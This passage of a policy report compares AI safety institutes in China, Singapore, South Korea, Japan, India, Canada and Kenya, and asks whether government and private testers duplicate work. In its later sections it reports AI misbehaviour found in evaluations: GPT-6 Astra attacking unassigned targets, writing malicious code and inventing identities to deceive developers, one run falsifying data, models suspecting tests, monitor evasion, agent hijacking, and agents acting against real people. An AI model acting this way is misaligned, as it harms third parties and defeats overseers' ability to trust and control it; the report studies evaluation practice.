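DigiChina notes that all of CnAISDA's members are subject to state supervision, but so are Chinese universities and laboratories that have not joined. CnAISDA's claim to represent China is better evidence of state control, because a group of professors could hardly keep speaking for the country to foreign governments if their own government objected. The state therefore probably has the final say over CnAISDA's existence and its most sensitive statements, which would make CnAISDA a governmental network even if academics run it from day to day.

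The table applies the same questions to CnAISDA and three of its members.

| | CnAISDA | CAICT | Shanghai AI Laboratory | BAAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who founded or backs it? | Eight institutions, with government support | The industry ministry | The state supports it | The state supports it |
| Who pays for it? | Probably its members | Unclear how much comes from the ministry | State support and commercial work, in unclear proportions | Unclear how much comes from the state |
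| Who decides what it publishes? | Unknown | Unclear how far the ministry is involved | Publishes risk tests under its own name, but the final say is unclear | Unclear |
| Who can close it? | Probably the state | Probably the ministry | Probably the state | Probably the state |

### Three members that do the work

CAICT fits the description of a government institute better than CnAISDA does. It is a government think tank that evaluates AI systems, helps write standards and advises policymakers. In 2026 it invited Chinese companies to register for a first batch of safety and security assessments, according to the newsletter ChinAI. Because companies sign up for them, the assessments resemble the voluntary testing in Britain and the United States more than testing under the EU's legal powers.

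The Shanghai AI Laboratory probably has the strongest technical team. It develops its own frontier models and runs OpenCompass, a system that compares models on hundreds of benchmarks. In July 2025 it published a framework for managing severe risks, written with Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation. For each risk, the framework sets an early-warning level and a red line that no model should cross. The risks include cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation, deception, self-replication, and AI research that escapes human control. In an accompanying report, the laboratory tested 18 Chinese and foreign models against these levels. It used UK AISI's Inspect software, which should make its results easier to compare with those of institutes that use the same program.

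The laboratory also has a conflict of interest. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo et al., 2026), Paul Triolo of the Asia Society points out that it is a developer, a state-supported research institution and a commercial operation, as well as a potential evaluator of other companies' models. He found little public evidence that it can legally demand unreleased models or that its findings affect official approval. UK AISI has no legal power to demand models either, but it does not build rival ones. Alibaba would have good commercial reasons not to show an unreleased model to a competing laboratory.

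BAAI is more of a convener. It is closely involved in the IDAIS dialogues, according to IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, and it has worked with Singapore on red-teaming. Cooperation with Americans is harder because the US government put BAAI on its Entity List in March 2025, which stops organisations under US jurisdiction from trading with BAAI or transferring technology to it. Non-commercial contact is still legal, but an American evaluator might hesitate to join a test with BAAI if it meant sharing software.

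### Outside the coalition

The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI) opened in September 2024, five months before CnAISDA, and is not a member of it. Yi Zeng directs the institute. Singer and colleagues describe it as working like a safety institute for the city of Beijing, and it appears to test Chinese models. Its researchers have also studied the risks of AI agents and developed a benchmark called ForesightSafety Bench.

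Beijing-AISI is outside the coalition but has ties to it. Zeng is one of the experts on CnAISDA's website, and his other employer, the Institute of Automation, is a founding member. The two bodies' work can also be complementary. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, when security problems with the AI agent program OpenClaw became a national concern, Beijing-AISI produced a tool for auditing its security, while CAICT and two universities disclosed a vulnerability and supplied a patch.

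Concordia AI, whose founder and chief executive is Brian Tse, is closer to Western independent evaluators. It runs a platform that tracks the risks of frontier models, which it describes as independent evaluation. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. By August its risk scores had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold, according to its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*.

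Concordia AI also publishes a yearly report on Chinese AI safety and hosts conferences, so foreigners learn much of what they know about the field from one of its participants. Concordia AI and the Shanghai laboratory may overlook the same risks because Concordia AI helped write the laboratory's framework.

The International Research Network on AI Development and Governance (AIR Net) has a broader purpose. It began in Beijing on 29 October 2025 at a conference of the Alliance of International Science Organizations (ANSO), which supports scientific cooperation among countries in China's Belt and Road Initiative. ANSO (2025) described AIR Net as an open platform for collaboration, particularly with developing countries. Zeng and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge co-chair the network.

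AIR Net brings together individual researchers, not governments. Its paper *The Role and Mission of Researchers in AI Development and Governance* (2025) lists members from Brazil, Russia, Germany and elsewhere, as well as people from Tsinghua, CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. In its first joint statement, AIR Net asks researchers to do foundational science, protect ethical values, contribute to policy and listen to the public, but does not propose testing models. It therefore overlaps with CnAISDA mainly in international outreach, though AIR Net can include foreign academics as members, while CnAISDA represents China.

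### Commitments from Chinese companies

China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA) superficially resembles the Frontier Model Forum but has much more state involvement. The industry ministry guides it, and a former vice minister chairs its strategic committee, according to SESEC's *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026* (2026).

In December 2024 the alliance published safety commitments signed by 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. The companies promised to set up safety teams, test their models, protect data and infrastructure, be open about their models, and advance frontier safety research. The commitments closely resemble those that developers from several countries made at the Seoul summit.

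A revised version of the commitments came out at CnAISDA's session in July 2025. It broadened the commitment on frontier research to include preventing risks and assessing misuse in high-risk settings, but didn't specify which frontier risks it covered. It also added a seventh commitment, on international dialogue.

Sources differ on who endorsed the new version. Concordia AI counted 22 signatories, the original 17 plus five more, while AI Frontiers reported that DeepSeek and other important companies were absent from the second round. The accounts may differ because the official website lists everyone who has ever signed, including companies that did not endorse the revision.

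CAICT has collected 43 examples of how companies carry out the commitments, but Concordia AI found the examples too generic to show what any one company does. AI Frontiers reported in 2025 that none of the Chinese companies that had signed the separate Seoul commitments had fulfilled them.

### Weak commitment or room to act?

Sceptics can argue that a government serious about frontier risks would have given CnAISDA staff, money and the power to test models. Singer and colleagues thought that officials supported it mostly because they wanted to take part in global discussions. China regulates AI in other ways, but its 2023 rules on generative AI mainly require companies to check for politically sensitive content. Alvin Wang Graylin, also of the Asia Society, reported in 2026 that regulators still focused on controlling information and that Chinese developers mostly did not treat loss of control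 as a priority.

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of AI but gave it medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that many academic discussions of AI governance have had little influence on policy. The state also has its own channel for ideas about AI risk. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a non-binding risk framework from two organisations under the Cyberspace Administration, China's most powerful internet regulator. The framework might lead to technical standards or even regulation.

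The more favourable interpretation is that a coalition let experts start work before ministries had agreed on who should be in charge. Several organisations wanted to be China's institute, and several government bodies shape the country's AI rules, so choosing one institute could have taken much longer. Triolo thinks the design is deliberate and notes that China also relies on overlapping institutions in semiconductors and quantum technology. In his view, Shanghai is building the testing tools while Beijing works out which risks to test for.

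CnAISDA's coalition structure is poor evidence of weak commitment, because Canada, France and India also built their institutes from existing organisations. Its lack of dedicated staff and money is much better evidence, but only about CnAISDA, since CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory were testing models anyway.

There are signs that officials have adopted some of the experts' concerns, as we would expect if the experts had used their head start well. In April 2025 the Party's Politburo discussed systems for monitoring AI, warning of risks and responding to emergencies. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping spoke about AI safety at the Shanghai conference, and a leading safety researcher joked to Triolo that the remarks "could have been written by me". That September, Concordia AI reported that China's AI regulator had raised the dangers of losing control of AI and of its use in biology. None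 of this proves that CnAISDA changed anyone's mind, because officials could also have learned about these risks from foreign research or from the summer's accidents.

Both interpretations may be partly right. The government could have supported CnAISDA mainly for diplomatic reasons while its members used the platform to press for more. The state's next steps should be more informative than the 2025 design. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reported that the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wanted a comprehensive system for controlling AI risks set up quickly. His call came more than two years after the Party had first planned a supervision system, which suggests that the ministries have been slow. The experts' early start would have proved useful if the new system let CAICT or another member test models before release, but if the security services built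 it without them, CnAISDA would look more like a diplomatic project.

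## Singapore, Japan, South Korea, India, Canada and Kenya

Governments with smaller institutes often rely on universities, companies and charities for much of the work. Singapore, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Kenya belong to the International Network. India has an institute but is not a member.

### Singapore's university institute

Singapore made an existing research centre, the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, its AI safety institute. The centre does the technical work. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government agency for the digital economy, sets basic policy and deals with other countries' institutes, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *About Us*.

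IMDA and the National Research Foundation gave the centre a grant of S$50 million (about US$37 million), starting in October 2022. The Centre for Future Generations' *The global AI safety institute network, explained* lists this as the institute's setup funding. But the grant began a year before any government announced an AI safety institute, and it also pays for work on data sharing and training 100 researchers. It is unclear how much of the grant goes to AI safety.

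The institute specialises in languages and agents, and often works with one partner at a time. It worked with Japan's institute to translate local safety benchmarks, with South Korea's to study how agents leak data during routine tasks, and with Canada's to check whether language models that grade answers are consistent across languages. If an automatic grader is more lenient in Malay than in English, for example, a model could look safer in Malay than it is.

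The institute also studies emotional dependence on AI and people's habit of letting AI do their thinking. Rights groups complain that other government institutes neglect this kind of everyday harm.

### The AI Verify Foundation

IMDA set up the AI Verify Foundation in 2023 to develop testing tools with outside organisations. The foundation has two tiers of members. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* lists nine premier members: Amazon Web Services, Dell, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Red Hat, Salesforce, the testing firm Resaro and IMDA itself. The general members are mostly companies, including Adobe, Alibaba Cloud and Ant Group, with some trade associations and public research bodies.

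Each premier member of the AI Verify Foundation appoints one representative to the governing committee. Only these representatives can vote; general members cannot. Under the foundation's charter, two-thirds of the representatives make a quorum, and a majority vote decides. With nine premier members, six representatives make a quorum and four of them can carry a decision, so the companies can outvote IMDA.

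However, the committee mainly gives "guidance" on strategy, products and membership. According to a footnote in the charter, neither tier has the rights that company law gives to the members of such a company. IMDA's *About artificial intelligence (AI)* suggests that the premier members have more power, describing them as setting the Foundation's strategic directions. The charter is better evidence because it contains the rules.

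The four questions about control mostly point to the state:

- IMDA founded the Foundation.
- IMDA funds at least some of its programmes, but how much the members pay is not established.
- The Foundation publishes its own tools and reports. The committee advises on them, but IMDA probably has the final say as owner.
- IMDA can presumably close it, because the Foundation is its wholly owned subsidiary, as the AI Verify Foundation's *About the Foundation* confirms.

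The Foundation is therefore a governmental body with mostly private members, like the NIST consortium in the United States. Its member companies have a formal vote, but committee proceedings are confidential unless the committee decides otherwise, so outsiders can't easily tell how the companies use it. For example, the public might never find out if a premier member argued against a test that its own products would fail.

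### Singapore's testing tools and pilots

The Foundation has two main tools, both free. The AI Verify toolkit tests whether older kinds of AI, such as programs that score loan applications, are fair and robust and make decisions people can understand. Project Moonshot tests applications built on large language models, using benchmark questions and simulated attacks. One sample question is whether nasi lemak, a coconut rice dish, is Indian, and a model with little information about Singapore might wrongly answer yes.

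MLCommons and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence were among the outside partners that helped design the Moonshot tool. Singapore's institute has since used it in the International Network's joint testing of agents.

In February 2025 the AI Verify Foundation and IMDA started a pilot that paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* explains that most AI testing had concentrated on models, whereas businesses need to know whether a whole application works. A hospital's application may need to be much more accurate than an office helpdesk built on the same model. It may also fail because of the hospital's own data or software, which a test of the model alone would miss.

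The pilot accepted only AI applications that were in use or about to be, and required an outside organisation to test them. In July 2025 it became a permanent programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. Each test lasts up to three months and ends in a published case study or report, according to the OECD's entry on the *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026).

Regulators may observe unless a participant refuses, and passing a test does not bring regulatory approval. The right to refuse probably attracts companies that would not want a regulator to see their application fail, but it also means regulators may miss some of the most useful failures unless the published case study describes them.

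The testing firms have commercial reasons to take part, since they may charge for their work or use a free test to win a customer. IMDA and the Foundation plan to cover part of the fees, but the money would go to the company that uses the AI, not to the tester. A tester may therefore depend on the company whose product it is judging, as can also happen with frontier developers.

### Accrediting the testers

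On 14 October 2026 the Foundation accredited its first five testing firms: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. It checks a firm's technical competence, finances, operations and track record, and the accreditation lasts a year. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) reported that each firm is approved only for particular kinds of test.

The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* in Singapore resembles a proposal by Cavanaugh and Camilleri for Britain, but it also has a commercial purpose, as it requires firms to commit to doing business in Singapore. It charges them no fees, so the Foundation doesn't earn more by approving more firms.

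Resaro is both an accredited tester and a premier member of the Foundation, with a vote on its governing committee. There is no sign that the Foundation treated Resaro leniently, and the committee may have had no part in accrediting it. But the Foundation should say who makes accreditation decisions and whether members with an interest in them recuse themselves.

On the same day, IMDA released a guide to testing AI agents. It tells testers to examine everything an agent does during a task, not only the final result. IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, gave the example of an agent that exploited a flaw in a gym's booking system to remove another person from the waiting list. A tester who checked only whether the user got into the class might have counted this as a success.

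The guide draws on the Sandbox, research by Singapore's institute and advice from more than 20 industry participants. It is the best evidence that the two bodies complement each other, because the Foundation brings experience with real applications and the institute brings research on how to test agents.

### South Korea's consortium

South Korea opened its institute in November 2024 inside ETRI, a state-funded research institute for electronics and telecommunications. At the opening, 24 companies, universities and research institutes signed a memorandum to work together on AI safety research, policy and evaluation. The Korea Times (2024) reported that the signatories included the technology companies Naver, Kakao and KT, and the universities Seoul National University and KAIST.

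The members carry out small joint projects, according to the Korea AI Safety Institute's *Collaboration*. They can contribute staff, technology and computing infrastructure, and in return they get information about safety methods and foreign rules. In Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"*, the institute's director, Kim Myuhng-joo, promised to share solutions so that safety regulations would not become obstacles for companies. A Korean company that sells a chatbot in Europe, for example, could learn early what tests it may need to pass.

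Under the institute's plan for the consortium, members send information and advice to the government and receive policy direction from it. The institute also passes research findings to the International Network. The plan is still marked as a proposal, so it is weak evidence of how the consortium works in practice. But the consortium is probably governmental, because a state institute set it up and, under the plan, it takes policy direction from the government. It is unclear who chooses its projects, whether members pay fees and whether they can publish without permission.

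One known product is the Korean edition of the International AI Safety Report, published in March 2026. Experts at the Korea AI Safety Institute translated it, and the institute's *2025년 국제 인공지능 안전 보고서 한국어 버전 공개* (2026) explains that they added examples of Korean law and technology from consortium members. This work is useful but much easier than testing a frontier model together.

The institute needs help with testing. It had only six technical evaluators in September 2026, compared with 200 in Britain and 34 in the United States, according to Edaily's *AI 안전 평가 인력 英 200명·美 34명…한국은 고작 ‘6명’* (2026). It also had much less money and computing power than the British, American and Japanese institutes. A year earlier, Kim told Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks*, that he expected a sharp rise in funding for 2026 and closer work with companies such as the American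 firm Scale AI.

박 (2026) reported in *오픈AI, 보안 이어 '안전' 韓과 협력 강화…AI안전연구소와 MOU* that the institute signed a memorandum with OpenAI in June 2026 on the safety of advanced AI and its use in high-risk fields. It is not established whether the memorandum gives the institute access to unreleased models. Even if it does, six people could examine only a few risks before a typical release.

Selectstar, a private Korean evaluation company, also designs tests and simulated attacks for AI services that businesses already use, while the institute is building a national system for safety evaluation, according to 정 (2026), in *[AI 세이프가드] ③ AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다……한국의 'AI 안전 시험장' 가보니*. Their work overlaps, but companies hire Selectstar mainly to fix their own products.

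The consortium has a conflict of interest because Naver and Kakao, which develop AI models, are helping with research on how to evaluate products like their own. Kim has also described the institute as a supporter of Korean companies, not a regulator. The universities may provide some balance, though that depends largely on who designs the tests.

None of the founding members obviously spoke for the public, either. In a November 2026 interview, *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"* (김, 2026), Kim said that AI could harm even people who don't use it, and that citizens needed somewhere to discuss new worries about it. A consortium of companies and researchers is poorly suited to host that discussion.

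### Japan's ministries and working groups

Japan's institute is mainly a coordinator. Its secretariat is in the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under the economy ministry, and about ten ministries and agencies help govern it, alongside several public research institutes. In 2024 the Centre for Future Generations described the institute's evaluation work as figuring out how to design and carry out tests. The institute published guides to safety evaluation and red-teaming in September of that year.

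Coordination is useful because AI risks fall under many ministries. If a hospital robot injured a patient, for instance, the health and economy ministries might both have relevant rules. A shared institute can give them the same technical advice, but it also has to satisfy many ministries.

Businesses take part through working groups, which cover healthcare, robotics, data quality and conformity assessment (checking whether a product meets a standard). Companies bring practical problems from their industries. A robotics company might point out, for example, that a test written for chatbots can't detect a robot arm moving too fast near a person. In return, companies help shape the guidance and learn early about standards their customers may later expect.

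The Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI セーフティ年次レポート 2025* (2026) has separate headings for standards, the use of AI in industry and society, evaluation methods, and international cooperation. This is consistent with the institute's close work with business. The secretariat publishes the annual report, but it is not established whether companies can block or change a working group's findings.

Japan's arrangement is more clearly governmental than Singapore's because Japan has no separate foundation in which companies vote. Japanese companies may still have considerable informal influence, since the institute needs their knowledge to write guidance for their industries.

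### India's hub and spokes

India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced an AI safety institute in January 2025. It has a hub-and-spoke design, in which universities and other organisations carry out projects for the IndiaAI Mission, the government's national AI programme.

After a public call for proposals on particular subjects, the Mission selects and funds projects to build tools or methods. It chose the first eight projects in October 2024, before the institute existed. One team, at the Indian Institute of Technology Jodhpur, works on machine unlearning, which means removing the influence of particular data from a trained model. This could help if a hospital discovered that a model had memorised patients' records. The Mission also selected a project on auditing algorithms by CivicDataLabs, a non-governmental group.

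Later projects included detecting deepfakes and measuring gender bias in language models that advise farmers. The gender bias project illustrates what a local institute can add, since an American evaluator would be unlikely to notice if a model gave women in Indian villages worse farming advice.

Like France, India could start quickly by using researchers it already had. The design also spreads the work over many places, so one group's mistake is less likely to affect the others. But, as with Britain's grants, project money does not create a permanent testing team. If a developer offered India an unreleased model for two weeks, the hub would need people who could stop their other work, agree on tests and handle confidential material.

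The spokes are more independent than the hub because a university can employ its own researchers and usually publish their findings. But the ministry decides which subjects get money, so an academic who wanted to test a government AI system might struggle to get funding from the Mission. It is unclear whether grant agreements require approval before publication.

### Canada's research money

Canada launched its institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. That is less per year than Britain's institute gets, but the Centre for Future Generations considered the funding stable because it does not depend on a new decision every year.

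The institute has two streams of research. The National Research Council, a federal agency, runs projects that the government asks for. CIFAR, a research charity that also manages much of Canada's national AI strategy, runs a programme in which researchers propose their own projects. CIFAR distributes government money to the successful applicants, most of whom work at universities.

The programme's first directors were both academics, Catherine Régis of the Université de Montréal and Nicolas Papernot of the University of Toronto. Its projects have included protecting courts from AI-generated evidence and reducing bias against dialects. The dialect project suggests that CIFAR's work extends beyond the security risks that Britain's institute now emphasises.

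CIFAR seems to choose projects fairly independently of the government. Academics lead the programme and researchers suggest the topics. Officials who want a particular study can use the other stream, so ministers have less reason to interfere with CIFAR's choices. However, the government sets the budget and overall purpose, and it can decline to renew the funding. It is unclear whether officials can veto individual projects.

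Independence from the applicants may be harder. Canada's AI researchers are concentrated in a few institutes, above all Mila in Montreal, the Vector Institute in Toronto and Amii in Edmonton, so the people best qualified to judge a proposal may well have worked with the person who wrote it. Using foreign reviewers and publishing the reasons for each award could help.

The two streams complement each other. An academic might find that automatic graders are biased against speakers of a dialect, and the Research Council could then correct for the bias in a government test. Canada's contribution to the British-led Alignment Project gives Canadian researchers another possible source of funding.

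### Who does the work in Kenya?

Kenya is the only African member of the International Network. It took part in the Network's third joint test, and the earlier test in ten languages included Kiswahili. It is unclear which Kenyan organisation provided the translators and testers, or who paid them.

Several research groups could do such work, and they do not depend mainly on the Kenyan state:

- The ILINA Program in Nairobi supports African researchers who study AI safety and governance.
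- CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, studies AI policy. It has received money from AI4D Africa, a programme that Canada's International Development Research Centre and the Swedish aid agency started.
- Masakhane, a network of researchers across Africa, builds datasets and language tools for African languages. Some of its projects got grants from the Lacuna Fund, whose founders include Google's charitable arm and the Rockefeller Foundation.

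These groups have local knowledge that a richer institute can't easily buy. A model may refuse a dangerous request in English but answer it in Kiswahili, or in Sheng, the mixed slang of young people in Nairobi. A translator in London might write correct Kiswahili that nobody in Nairobi would type.

But foreign funders may have different priorities from Kenyans. Adan and colleagues found that African evaluators depend on outside resources, and Kenyan teams risk the same dependence. A team with a two-year grant and free computing credits could do excellent work and then have to stop when these run out.

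Kore and Dhawan warn in *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* that institutes in poorer countries could become token members if they lack money and technical staff. Kenya's membership gives it a say in the Network's work, but that say matters less if Kenya can't run its own tests. Richer members could pay for a small permanent team in Nairobi and let it choose some of the tests. Otherwise Kenya may mostly supply translations for tests that others designed.

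### The six arrangements compared

| Country | Host | Outside members | Who pays | Who publishes | Main relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre at a university; IMDA owns the AI Verify Foundation | Mostly companies, through the Foundation | IMDA and the National Research Foundation fund the centre; members' payments to the Foundation not established | The institute and the Foundation; IMDA probably has the final say over the Foundation | Complement |
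| Japan | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Companies in working groups | The state; companies' share not established | The institute's secretariat; companies' influence not established | Complement |
| South Korea | ETRI | 24 founding companies, universities and research institutes | The state funds the institute; funding of consortium projects not established | The institute; members' right to publish not established | Complement |
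| India | IndiaAI Mission | Universities and other project teams | The Mission | Probably the project teams; any approval rules not established | Substitution, since the teams do the hub's technical research |
| Canada | Federal government, with research at CIFAR and the National Research Council | Mostly university researchers | The federal government | Probably the researchers for CIFAR projects; exact terms not established | Complement |
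| Kenya | Not established | No formal members established; independent research groups are active | Foreign aid agencies and foundations fund some groups; ILINA's funders and the state's share not established | The research groups publish their own work | Probably substitution |

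## Which tasks need a government and which need an outsider

In India, and probably in Kenya, outsiders do much of the testing because the state has few testers. Britain and the United States have both government and private testers, who often examine the same models. Some people conclude that this duplication wastes effort. Others think the two groups need each other, and still others think private testing gives governments an excuse to do less.

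A government is hard to replace when a test depends on secret knowledge or a developer refuses to cooperate, as is an outsider when someone has to criticise the government. For most other testing, the tester's skill, access and independence from the developer matter more than whether the tester is public or private.

### Do the testers repeat each other's work?

The duplication argument has four premises:

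- Government institutes and outside evaluators test the same models for the same hazards.
- They have similar access and use similar methods.
- A second test of that kind adds little.
- Skilled staff and companies' time are scarce.

If all four are true, the testers are wasting part of their effort.

Government institutes and non-governmental groups test for some of the same hazards. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists nine outside testers for one developer. The US institute and UK AISI both tested cyber, biological and chemical abilities. SecureBio also covered biology, and the security firm Pattern Labs also covered cyberattacks. But METR tested whether the model could automate AI research or copy itself without permission, and Apollo tested for deception. Neither government institute's entry included those subjects.

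UK AISI has had little time to test some models before release. According to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, it had seven days with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before the model's release in September 2025, eight days with Claude Opus 4.5 that November, and three working days with Opus 4.6 early the next year. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* says that even the institute's lightest tests, which are automated, take one to two weeks, including checking and writing up the results. The most thorough tests, in which experts attack the model by hand, can take several weeks.

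Institutes can save time by pooling their work, as the AI Security Institute and the US institute did when they jointly tested the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. But when time is short, it sometimes helps to have more testers. If a company opens a model to outsiders for only three days, five teams working at once can get more done than one.

How much a second test adds depends on its method. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that a test can prove that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one. In one early test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 per cent of the software flaws of one common kind. When other researchers gave the same model better tools, it exploited 71 per cent on the first attempt and all of them with several attempts. A second tester who copied the original set-up would probably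 have got about 5 per cent again.

A second test that gives the same answer as the first can still be useful if the first tester had a stake in the result. Anthropic judged that Claude Fable 5.1 posed a low risk of dangerously speeding up AI research, and METR's outside tests were consistent with this. Readers therefore have more reason to believe this reassuring conclusion than if it came only from the company selling the model.

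### Who tested GPT-6 Astra

The remaining premise is that institutes and outsiders have similar access and methods, which is easiest to check on a real model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published on 3 September 2026, describes tests by UK AISI and several private evaluators.

| Tester | Subject | Access | Time | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Attacks on forbidden targets, sabotage of safety research, ability to evade monitors | Included the model's raw reasoning | "Limited" for the monitoring tests, otherwise not stated | Malicious actions in 60 of 499 simulated hacking tasks; no sabotage of safety research |
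| Apollo Research | Deception and sabotage | Near-final version, with visible reasoning for two days | Three days | Falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one task |
| SecureBio | Biological abilities and safeguards | Several versions, including one without the usual refusals | Not stated | Its highest score yet on the virology test |
| Irregular, a security lab | Hacking ability | Not described | Not stated | 86 of 226 challenges solved on real software and hardware |
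| Gray Swan | Hidden instructions that hijack agents | Version with safeguards on | Not stated | Attackers succeeded in an estimated 8.5 per cent of scenarios, given 15 attempts |
| Four unnamed private organisations | Jailbreaks | Could see which safeguard had blocked a request | Not stated | No jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria |

UK AISI and Apollo both studied whether Astra would misbehave without being told to, but they used different scenarios. Both relied on simulations, and Astra often suspected that it was in one. Apollo saw such suspicions in 41 to 51 per cent of samples, depending on how much reasoning the model did, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence either way. UK AISI was also unsure how far these suspicions affected Astra's actions. Adding more testers who rely on simulations might therefore repeat the same error.

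UK AISI's and Irregular's tests were closer to complements. Irregular measured how well Astra could attack software, and UK AISI measured whether it would attack targets nobody had given it. The results are more useful together, because a model that ignores limits is more dangerous if it is also good at hacking.

SecureBio seems to have substituted for a government institute, because the card describes no government test of Astra's biological abilities. Gray Swan and the four unnamed organisations also tested for attacks that UK AISI's published work on Astra did not cover. The main text of the card reports no test by the US institute, but the institute may have tested the model privately under its agreement with OpenAI. If it did, outsiders can't tell whether its work overlaps with SecureBio's.

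The division of work also changes from model to model. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported that UK AISI did the outside testing of cyberattacks on simulated networks, which is closer to Irregular's area.

The closest thing to duplication was between SecureBio and OpenAI itself, which both ran SecureBio's virology questions. OpenAI got 55.8 per cent, or 63.1 per cent when it counted refusals as correct. SecureBio left refusals out and got 57.8 per cent. SecureBio's result mostly shows how much the score depends on how refusals are handled.

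Comparing OpenAI's tests with UK AISI's is much more informative. OpenAI gave Astra extremely hard hacking tasks and planted a tempting target outside the assignment. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had attacked such targets in 55 per cent of cases, but Astra never did. UK AISI also used hard hacking tasks, but made it look as if someone had left internet access on by accident. Astra took malicious actions in 12 per cent of the runs in which the instructions did not mention the internet. For example, it wrote malicious code for other people's software projects and invented identities to deceive their developers. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, the rate fell to 2 in 500.

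Someone who had seen only OpenAI's result might have thought the problem was solved, although OpenAI warned against that conclusion. UK AISI's test was clearly worth doing, even though it covered the same subject.

The duplication argument mostly fails for Astra. Too little testing was a bigger problem than too much, since Apollo had only three days and UK AISI could not complete its monitoring tests on longer tasks with tools. The argument is more persuasive as a case for coordination, because UK AISI tries to choose areas that others are not covering and can do this only if other testers tell it what they are working on.

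### What each side can offer

According to the complement argument, each side supplies what the other lacks:

- The state holds classified knowledge that improves its tests.
- The state can compel developers to cooperate.
- Outsiders can publish their findings and criticise the state.

In its case for state-run testing, UK AISI said that independent evaluators in general check companies' claims, help developers fix weaknesses, advance the science of testing and keep governments informed. It claimed only one additional advantage for state bodies, which is that they can use national security expertise. It explained that working out how a model could contribute to an attack often requires highly sensitive information about methods and attackers.

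Barnett and Thiergart argue that a tester can rule out misuse only by being better than the attackers at finding dangerous uses for a model. The abilities of the best state attackers are classified, so a private evaluator may not know how good it has to be.

This reasoning applies to weapons and state-backed hacking, but not to every hazard. UK AISI has no obvious secret knowledge about whether a model deceives its users, and its published work on Astra was mostly about misbehaviour and monitoring. That work was valuable, but a skilled private evaluator with the same access might have done it as well.

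The EU's AI Office can compel developers, but the second premise fails for the British and American institutes.

Outsiders can publish and criticise. But they may be tactful about a company if they need its invitation, as the Hugging Face investigators admitted, or about a government if they depend on its grants.

Government testers need outside critics too. The AI Security Institute has disclosed that during a routine cyber evaluation, AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations. It deserves credit for publishing this, but an institute investigating its own accident has much the same conflict of interest as a company investigating its own. An outside investigator would need the institute's logs, and so would depend on its consent.

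Governments and outsiders also have to share what they know. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes the institute's mission as informing governments, but it also publishes the main trends from research on more than 30 frontier systems. Private evaluators can compare these trends with their own results, which they can't do with the US institute's unpublished findings.

### Does private testing let governments off?

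Critics of private testing make two claims:

- It lets governments do less.
- Companies can withdraw their consent, so a system that depends on consent may fail when it matters most.

It is hard to show that private testing makes governments do less. The White House accord leaves outside auditors to check companies' controls, but the administration might have avoided binding rules even if no auditors had existed. Private groups were testing models before any government institute existed, and governments founded institutes anyway. In the EU, outside evaluators have a role in how developers comply with the law. The critics would have better evidence if a government cited private tests as its reason for rejecting public ones. Britain's business secretary instead cited the risk of losing access to foreign technology when he rejected compulsory testing.

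The testing of GPT-5.5 is clearer evidence that consent is a weak foundation. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with the model, but UK AISI could not properly test whether the final safeguards worked. OpenAI said its own outside testing campaigns had confirmed that the safeguards blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak for cyberattacks, and the public had to take its word for this.

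But the tester without enough access was a government institute. Replacing private evaluators with public ones would not have helped unless the public ones also had legal powers. The claim about consent is therefore an objection to all voluntary testing, public or private.

Defenders of private testing reply that nobody would test without it, which is close to true for some tasks. South Korea's institute has six technical evaluators, and the US institute has published no recent assessments of loss of control. If METR and Apollo stopped work, most governments would not have the staff to take over.

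This is a good reason not to discourage private testing, but it is a weak argument for keeping that testing voluntary, because a law could keep the existing experts testing by requiring developers to give them access. The EU has already partly done this.

### Who should write a test?

Deciding who should do what is easier for one test at a time. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, distinguish four ways to develop an evaluation:

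- A government develops it.
- A government develops it with a contractor, as the EU's AI Office has done for particular dangers.
- An outside group develops it with a grant.
- An AI company develops it directly.

Developing a test is different from running it. For example, SecureBio wrote the virology test, and OpenAI ran it on Astra. The distinction is not always clear, however.

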